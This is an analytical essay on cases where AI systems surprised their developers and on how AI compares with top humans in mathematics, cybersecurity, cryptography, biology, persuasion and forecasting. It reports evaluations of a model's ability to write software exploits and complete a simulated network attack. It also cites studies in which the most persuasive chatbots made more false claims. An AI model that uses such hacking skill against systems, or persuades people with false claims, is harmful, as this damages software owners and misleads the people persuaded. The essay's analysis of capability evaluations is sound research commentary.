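Researchers could get further in subjects where a computer can check an answer that no human has found, such as a proof of an open conjecture. They could give models of increasing size the same unsolved problems and measure how the success rate changes. But if every smaller model fails on every problem, the results won't show how close the next model is to solving one.

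## Cases in which AI systems surprised their builders

When an AI system does something its own developers did not expect, people often take this as a sign that AI is moving beyond human understanding. But a system can also surprise people simply because they expected too little of it. To judge a famous surprise, one needs to know:

- who did not expect the result
- whether the developers had trained the system for it
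- whether an existing trend pointed to it
- whether the system outperformed the best humans, or only people's expectations of it

### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players conventionally favoured the third or fourth. Commentators wondered whether the move was a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. He lost the game and later the match, four games to one.

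DeepMind had trained part of AlphaGo to predict what a strong human would play, and this part gave the move a probability of about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo chose it anyway because its search through possible continuations favoured it. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to win without teaching it this move. Its engineers could not have predicted the move either, because they were weaker Go players than AlphaGo.

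Five months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. That was some warning that it might beat Lee too, but Fan was a much weaker player, and Lee expected to lose one game at most.

AlphaGo played better than Lee over the match as a whole. Move 37 on its own is weaker evidence of superhuman ability than its fame suggests, because humans can sometimes find moves that almost no human would play. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in ten thousand, and its estimate was about the same for a move that Lee played in the fourth game. AlphaGo responded badly to Lee's move and lost that game.

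### GPT-3 and step-by-step prompting

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. For example, a user could write three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and the model would usually translate it. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy at adding three-digit numbers from about 34 to 80 per cent.

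GPT-3's ability to learn from a prompt surprised many outsiders, but OpenAI's researchers had been looking for it. The year before, they had found that GPT-2 could do some tasks nobody had trained it for, such as writing rough summaries. They made GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger and predicted that its ability to learn from a prompt would improve with size. GPT-3 exceeded what people expected of language models, but many schoolchildren can add three-digit numbers more reliably than it could.

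In 2022 researchers at Google showed that language models solve many more problems if the examples in the prompt include the working as well as the answer. On a set of school maths problems, this raised PaLM's score from 18 to 57 per cent. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then got a similar effect without examples. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems from 18 to 79 per cent. The method works because the model can use each result it writes down when it predicts what comes next.

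Neither group had changed the models, so the ability must have been there already. Researchers use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to show an ability it already has. Some hobbyists had noticed in 2020 that GPT-3 did better at arithmetic if it explained its working, but most researchers had not tested for this. Scores from ordinary prompts had not predicted the improvement. This makes test scores hard to extrapolate, because a better prompt can make a score jump without any change to the model. Here too, the models were solving problems that many children can solve.

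### The model that "taught itself" Bengali

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google AI program had learned Bengali without being trained to know it. James Manyika, a Google executive, said on the programme that the model could translate all of Bengali after very little prompting in the language.

The programme did not name the model, but PaLM was the most likely candidate. Within days Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had worked at Google, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali in its training data. Bengali made up only 0.026 per cent of the data, but PaLM had trained on 780 billion tokens, so this came to about 200 million tokens, or hundreds of books' worth.

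Google may well not have trained the model specifically to translate Bengali, but researchers already knew that a model trained on many languages can apply what it learns from one to another, and so needs much less text in each. More than 200 million people speak Bengali, so the ability was not superhuman. The people who were surprised seem not to have known what was in the training data. Nobody can read all 780 billion tokens of it, so a claim that a model was never trained for something is only as reliable as the search of its training data.

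### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's longer reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had made by training an existing language model, V3-Base, through trial and reward. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to copy and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question, the score was 86.7 per cent.

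The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began pausing partway through to reconsider its approach. DeepSeek's researchers presented these changes as striking and said they had not explicitly taught them. But they had rewarded correct answers, and longer reasoning often helps to produce them. OpenAI had also already reported, four months earlier, that its o1 model improved with more training of this kind and more time to think.

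Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues later tested V3-Base without this training and found that it already sometimes reconsidered its answers. They also found that a quirk in the training formula tended to make wrong answers longer, so some of the extra length probably did not come from better reasoning.

The improvement in the score was real, though. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and training can turn that occasional success into a reliable one. A score of 71 per cent was well above a typical entrant's, but the best students get every question right.

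### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills

The most important recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and software developers, so they could fix their software before others had similar models. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for its most dangerous abilities.

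To hack into software, an attacker usually has to find a flaw, called a vulnerability, and then develop a working way to take advantage of it, called an exploit. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Mythos Preview was much better at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's technical account of the model, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

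The table compares the two models. Anthropic designed the tests on Firefox and on open-source programs. ExploitGym and ExploitBench are newer, harder tests created largely by university researchers, and their results come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the simulated attack and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

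| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs fully taken over, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: successful exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: full success on 41 known flaws in the engine used by the Chrome browser | 0 | 21 |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

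The improvement looks very large in every row except the last. That row counts partial progress, while the others count only complete successes, so the scoring rules discussed in the previous section probably explain some of the contrast. In AISI's simulation, Mythos Preview completed about 38 per cent more steps than Opus 4.6 on average. It was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

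Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough to spend 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behaviour before staff began using it widely on 24 February. Because these signs were general, they don't show that Anthropic expected 181 working exploits in a test where its previous model had produced two.

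### How far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was

AISI had already been tracking growth in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete at least 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

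AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure them. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert more than eight hours, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the model could generate. The results therefore show that the model could do long tasks, but not how long a task would have to be for the model to start failing.

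*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gives the clearest estimate of how unexpected Mythos Preview was. The group combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. In June it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

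On these figures, someone who had extended the trend would have expected a model this good at writing exploits around November 2026, with a range from July 2026 to May 2027. They would have foreseen the capability but expected it seven months too late. That is a long time for people who have to repair software, especially if they had planned their work around the trend.

Epoch AI also explains why some people thought the jump was mostly hype. Some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was a month older than the later one and about as good as GPT-5.5. Several tests were also too easy to separate the best models. In AISI's simulated attack, the later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. The later version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it.

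### Whether it was better at finding flaws

It is much less clear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, records of serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. The timing suggests that the model was responsible, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage for this work, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model. Epoch AI adds that small, publicly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw someone has already found is easier than finding it in a large program.

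Mythos Preview had mixed results on two heavily checked pieces of software. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer said he saw "no evidence" that it found problems any better than earlier tools.

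The developers of curl had reportedly already used several AI scanners, so earlier models may have found nearly everything that Mythos Preview could. But curl may also have had few flaws left for any scanner to find, so a single, heavily checked program is a poor test of how much better a new scanner is. A fairer comparison would give old and new models the same budget to search the same unchecked software.

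Epoch AI found better evidence that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models and is better at judging how serious a flaw is. When Anthropic's contractors checked 198 of the model's reports, they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. These improvements save people a lot of work, because someone has to examine every report before repairing the software.

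### Comparison with human hackers

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that Mythos Preview had the skills of an advanced security researcher. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought the model was as good as elite researchers, but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Mozilla received free access to the model, so it is not completely neutral. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

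The strongest sign that Mythos Preview could outdo specialists comes from ExploitBench. Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's creators, had privately discussed a particular way of exploiting one flaw with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had rejected it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out the same plan "cleanly and flawlessly", Lee wrote, although nobody had published the technique. This is only one example, and because the two experts had already thought of the plan, it doesn't show that the model could do something they could not have imagined.

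Its advantages in speed and cost are easier to establish. AISI estimates that its simulated network attack would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Anthropic employees with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

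These results are evidence of capability more than of power. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the simulated networks, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed against some targets in Anthropic's own tests. For example, it found a serious flaw in software that keeps customers' programs separate on shared servers, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

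### Whether Anthropic trained it to hack

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. Someone who understands a complicated program well enough to repair it also knows much of what an attacker needs.

A contrary guess, plausible but made without inside information, is that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyber tasks through trial and reward. Hacking is almost ideal for this kind of training, because a computer can easily check whether an attack has worked and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic had also built hacking tests to check that its models were safe, and could have reused them for training. Mythos Preview improved most at hacking and a good deal at coding, but less in most other areas.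 Large jumps in a single skill have often come from training aimed at that skill, as in competition maths.

Mythos Preview was also ahead of trend in general capability, which weakens the argument from the uneven gains. On Anthropic's own index of general capability, the company's best models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months ahead. Epoch AI estimated that it was seven months ahead in hacking, with an interval that easily includes five. The comparison is rough because the two indexes measure different things against different groups of models, but the leads are similar enough that the one in hacking might not need a separate explanation.

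Later Claude models provide better evidence, because Anthropic deliberately did not train some of them on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) says this of Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 *System Card* (2026) says that any cyber skill the model has "likely reflects general capability gains rather than targeted training".

If Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is right, a model without cyber training should get better at hacking as it improves in general. Opus 5 did get better at finding flaws. On Anthropic's test with open-source programs, Opus 4.8 found a flaw that could crash the program in 61.5 per cent of cases. Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in 79.4 per cent, almost as many as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which scored 80 per cent, according to Quartz (2026). General improvement therefore seems to be enough to make a model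 very good at finding flaws.

The results for exploits are different. Opus 5 turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 roughly matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests of other abilities. If general ability were all that mattered, the gap in exploits should have been much smaller.

Direct training could explain the gap. Another possibility is that Mythos 5 has general abilities, such as keeping track of a long and delicate plan, that matter for exploits but hardly affect the other tests. Anthropic may also have held the Opus models back. It has said that it experimented with reducing cyber abilities while training Opus 4.7, and if it did anything similar with Opus 5, some of the gap would be intentional.

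The evidence supports Anthropic's account fairly well for finding flaws, but doesn't settle where the exploit skills came from. Anthropic's wording also allows for a middle case, in which a company doesn't explicitly try to teach hacking but still trains a model on thousands of programming tasks, some of which involve security. As with Bengali, the best way to find out would be to examine the training data, which only Anthropic can do for Mythos Preview.

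If the model's hacking skill came from direct training, Anthropic could have forecast a large improvement because it had chosen to aim for one. If the skill came from general improvement, companies could produce dangerous abilities even if they refused to train for them. Either way, Anthropic and AISI had been testing for hacking ability for years, so they were surprised only by how good the model was at it.

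### Why famous surprises cannot show how common surprises are

These cases show that AI systems can surprise even people who know them well. AISI revised its trend sharply upwards and still underestimated the next two models. Developers therefore cannot always foresee what their next model will do.

These cases don't show how often AI systems surprise their builders, because people rarely write about a model that did what everyone expected. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about a week after it announced Mythos Preview. By the company's calculation, Opus 4.7 was only one point above the trend in general capability, within the margin of error. Lists of AI surprises leave out both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's coding score.

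Even excellent forecasters would regularly be surprised. Suppose a company predicts a new model's scores on 40 skills, giving each a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the result. If those chances are accurate, about two of the 40 scores will still come out above their ranges. If journalists wrote about those skills after every release, readers might conclude that nobody understood the technology.

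A company may exaggerate a surprise to make its product sound powerful, or keep quiet about one to avoid looking careless, so the record can be misleading. To measure how often surprises happen, developers would have to publish their forecasts for every skill they test before each release, then report all the results, including the expected ones.

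## How AI compares with the best humans, field by field

Comparing AI with the best humans is a steadier measure of progress than how surprising its results are, because surprise depends on what people expected. By late 2026, AI had overtaken human mathematicians at solving open problems that others had posed. In cryptography and biology, it had done work that would be impressive from a specialist but was not clearly better than what the best specialists could do.

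### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below a number x, and its error depends on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single vertical line, where their real part is 1/2. If it is true, the error is never much larger than √x.

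Until October 2026, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing part of the region where they might lie. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in the estimated number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes up to 10^24. OpenAI's result guarantees that the estimate is within about 5 per cent of that number, while the full hypothesis would guarantee that it is within a billionth.

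On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simplified "toy" problem, and steered Claude to the corresponding setting in the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

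Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. Sergei Stepanov's older proof of a related result depends on counting how many times a function is zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this count. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. The chain for a sum over X numbers would have length √X, or a million links if X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

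Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Lean's central program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Within a day, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, had certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

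- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, some of them by outside programmers working in other languages, accepted the proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors. On 25 November a team at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version more than 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

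Mathematicians therefore knew that the proof was correct before they understood it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI models. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen assumptions that are proved only in the Lean code. This gives some support to the idea that AI can do things people cannot follow, but mathematicians were able to check the proof almost immediately and may well understand it in time.

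The proof leaves open whether a human could have found one. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready, and according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. If Masullo or someone else repairs the draft, a human will have come close to solving the problem at almost the same time.

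### Hundreds of other open problems

Alpöge's expertise makes it hard to judge how much of the Riemann proof to credit to Claude. OpenAI's October release is better evidence of what a model can do with little help, because most of its results reportedly came from a single prompt. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

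According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372. The model completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 (about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of the original list) and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

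They estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,000 to $11,000 for each result it released. Even the higher figure is what a research mathematician earns in a month or two, and specialists had failed for decades to solve many of these problems.

A list of successes could still mislead if AI companies picked obscure problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) avoids this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and counting how many of the top 100 have been solved. Thirty-two were solved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. That is at least 68 times the average rate over those 34 years and 16 times the rate in the best year.

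The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is. It may also favour problems that have stayed open for a long time, which would make earlier decades look less productive. But neither bias seems large enough to explain a factor of 68. The count includes work by people with heavy AI assistance as well as work by AI alone.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general claim) made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's October release, they made up 21 per cent. These figures don't support some sceptics' earlier suggestion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples because a fast computer can try many candidates.

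At this pace, AI would run out of problems on the list in little more than a year. The mathematician Terence Tao has compared good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent an unsolved problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but Tao (2026) points out that very few are worth solving, because most of the answers would teach us nothing about anything else. Solving stated problems is only part of a mathematician's work, and the number AI has solved is weak evidence of how well it chooses new ones.

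Problems also differ in how much a solution settles. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes two proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November. Researchers have long regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP, which remains open. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers, and holds that the work needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of n. Anthropic proved that the work grows at least as fast as

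exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c, and OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2^n steps. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, Anthropic's bound comes to about half a million steps, while 2^1000 is a number with 302 digits. Both proofs settle the conjecture, but they leave almost all of that gap unexplained.

### A record that rose by three

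AI achieved less in the search for complicated elliptic curves. Elliptic curves have equations such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians study the points on them whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. A curve's rank is the number of independent points needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit.

Mathematicians took 18 years to get from rank 28 to rank 29. In September 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within days, as Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. They used a fairly simple prompt, though both know the field well. By 17 October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had taken the record back with a curve of rank at least 32 (theHigherGeometer, 2026).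 Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the 32 points, so anyone can check that they lie on the curve.

The size of this gain depends on how one measures it. The record rose by three within weeks, whereas the previous increase of one had taken 18 years. But it rose only from 29 to 32, and the searches used a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The searches made an existing method much faster but did not settle whether ranks have a limit.

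### Cryptography

Claude Mythos Preview, the model known for its hacking skills, found a flaw in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate to become an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Nobody can guess a long cryptographic key, but an attacker who finds a flaw like this one may not have to guess all of it.

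Anthropic described the attack in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). The model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Each extra bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so a machine that would need ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key could try every 64-bit key in 18 seconds. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had yet deployed it, so the attack endangered no real signatures.

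The model found something that expert reviewers had missed, but people have made comparable discoveries. In 2022, the researchers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate for the same kind of standard, with an attack that took about an hour on one processor core. Their attack did more damage than the one on HAWK because it recovered the secret key outright. The HAWK result is therefore good evidence that AI can work quickly at the level of leading cryptographers, but not that it has surpassed them.

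### Biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Together the agents worked almost 20,000 hours, about as many as one person works in ten years. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

The announcement led to a dispute about how new the discovery was. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

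Even if Anthropic is right on both points, a human team had apparently reached the same result. The search would then be an example of AI doing faster what people can already do. The search also covered only the work that computers can do alone. Biologists have to make the enzymes and test them in cells to learn what they do.

### Persuasion

Many stories about godlike AI depend on its ability to talk people into things, as in Hinton's worry about who pulls the levers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with almost 77,000 adults in Britain. They discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted their agreement by about 16 points on average.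 Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

Packing the conversation with facts and evidence made the models much more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The models did not seem to use any secret psychological tricks. The most persuasive versions also made more false claims.

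That experiment did not include human persuaders, but smaller ones have. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 participants, in which people took a quiz while either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards particular answers. They chose those answers about eight percentage points more often when the persuader was the model. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for success, but they were ordinary people recruited online.

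Professionals are a harder test. In a study of almost 5,000 Americans, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues compared messages by GPT-4 with those by experts in political persuasion, and found that the model rivalled the experts and did better on some issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that a short conversation with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of professional campaign advertisements tested in earlier elections. But a canvasser who could talk to each voter for several minutes might also beat an advertisement.

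These results weaken but don't refute the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will gain little advantage in persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about persuading people to act against their own interests. The participants in these experiments had agreed to the conversation and only had to move a slider or answer a quiz. Moving someone 16 points on housing policy doesn't show that a chatbot could persuade them to hand over their savings. AI's clearest advantage is that it can hold millions of such conversations at once, which no team of human experts could do.

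### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction about forecasting. The best human comparison is with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test scores forecasts by squared error, adjusted for question difficulty, so lower scores are better. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Always answering 50 per cent would score about 0.25.

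Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would close the gap in about 15 months. The institute's own projection put parity in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Parity would fit the prediction that AI will gain little, because Narayanan and Kapoor think good human teams are already close to the limit. Progress after parity would test the prediction better. If models level off at around 0.08, the remaining error may be irreducible. If they keep improving at the same rate for two more years, they will cut the superforecasters' error by about 40 per cent, and the prediction will have been wrong.

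Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis are a small example of humans and AI both doing badly. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of 2026. Claude put the chance of a Riemann proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent, and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Claude was right to give a lower number because its question was narrower, but it was far too confident. One event cannot show whether humans or AI forecast better, but it does show that a model family can be very good at solving a problem and still poor at predicting that someone is about to solve it.

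### From capability to output

Doing one task much faster doesn't necessarily produce much more of what people want. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that coding takes up a share f of the work behind each release, and that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

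1 / ((1 − f) + f/2.8)

This equals 1.3 if f is about 0.36. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to approve it. On these assumptions, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent. The calculation is crude, because activity is a poor measure of speed and programmers may be putting more into each release. AI could also raise this limit by speeding up testing and decisions.

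Gains are even less visible in the economy as a whole. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. One reason is that a large gain in a small occupation hardly affects the total. If AI made 2 per cent of workers 30 per cent more productive, the economy's output would rise by about 0.6 per cent, spread over however many years the change took.

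People who expect much larger effects reply that the effects of a new technology always lag behind it. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around steam engines. This reply is reasonable, and the software figures look like an early stage of the same process, with more code but not yet many more products that people use. But we would also see low productivity growth if AI were never going to have a large effect, so the reply explains the figures but isn't evidence that a boom is coming.

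AI's capability has jumped most in mathematics, but so far with almost no practical effect. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners use constantly. In theory it reduces a factor of log n to (log n)^0.9999999999999, which for a billion data points saves less than a billionth of the work. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them, as mathematical ideas often have. That could take a long time if mathematicians have to read everything first, and much less time if AI systems can also find the applications.

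### What the strongest results have in common

AI has done best where a computer can check the answer quickly. Developers can use such checks to train models by trial and reward, and people can use them afterwards to discard the failures. OpenAI's model completely solved about 6 per cent of the problems on its list, yet this was a historic success because mathematicians could keep the correct proofs and ignore the rest. A doctor whose diagnoses were right 6 per cent of the time would be dangerous, because patients couldn't quickly tell which were correct.

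In the most impressive cases, people had also stated the goal precisely beforehand. Riemann had written down his hypothesis, and HAWK's designers had published what an attacker would have to do. However, easy checking and a clear goal do not guarantee an impressive result. Anyone can verify the rank of an elliptic curve from a list of points, but the record rose by only three.

Williams suggests that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky offers the more worrying prediction that the methods will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI.

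They disagree less than it seems, because "testable" is a matter of degree. A computer can check a proof in hours or less, and a survey can measure within minutes whether a chatbot changed someone's mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used such measurements to train models to choose more persuasive replies. Forecasts take weeks or years to score. AI research lies in between, since a small experiment may take an hour but a full-scale test of a new method can take months and be very expensive. A decision such as how to end a war can't be repeated with everything else unchanged, so neither a person nor a machine can learn to make such decisions by trial and reward, as Claude can learn to write proofs.

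## Measured trends and what is extrapolated from them

Many forecasts of superintelligence within a few years start from a graph of how quickly AI has been improving. The forecaster picks a level at which AI could take over AI research, works out when the trend will reach it, and then uses an argument like Good's to get from there to superintelligence. The best-known graph comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced models. It plots each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

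### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. The average time of their successful attempts becomes the length of the task. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

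Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A more capable model has a higher a, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

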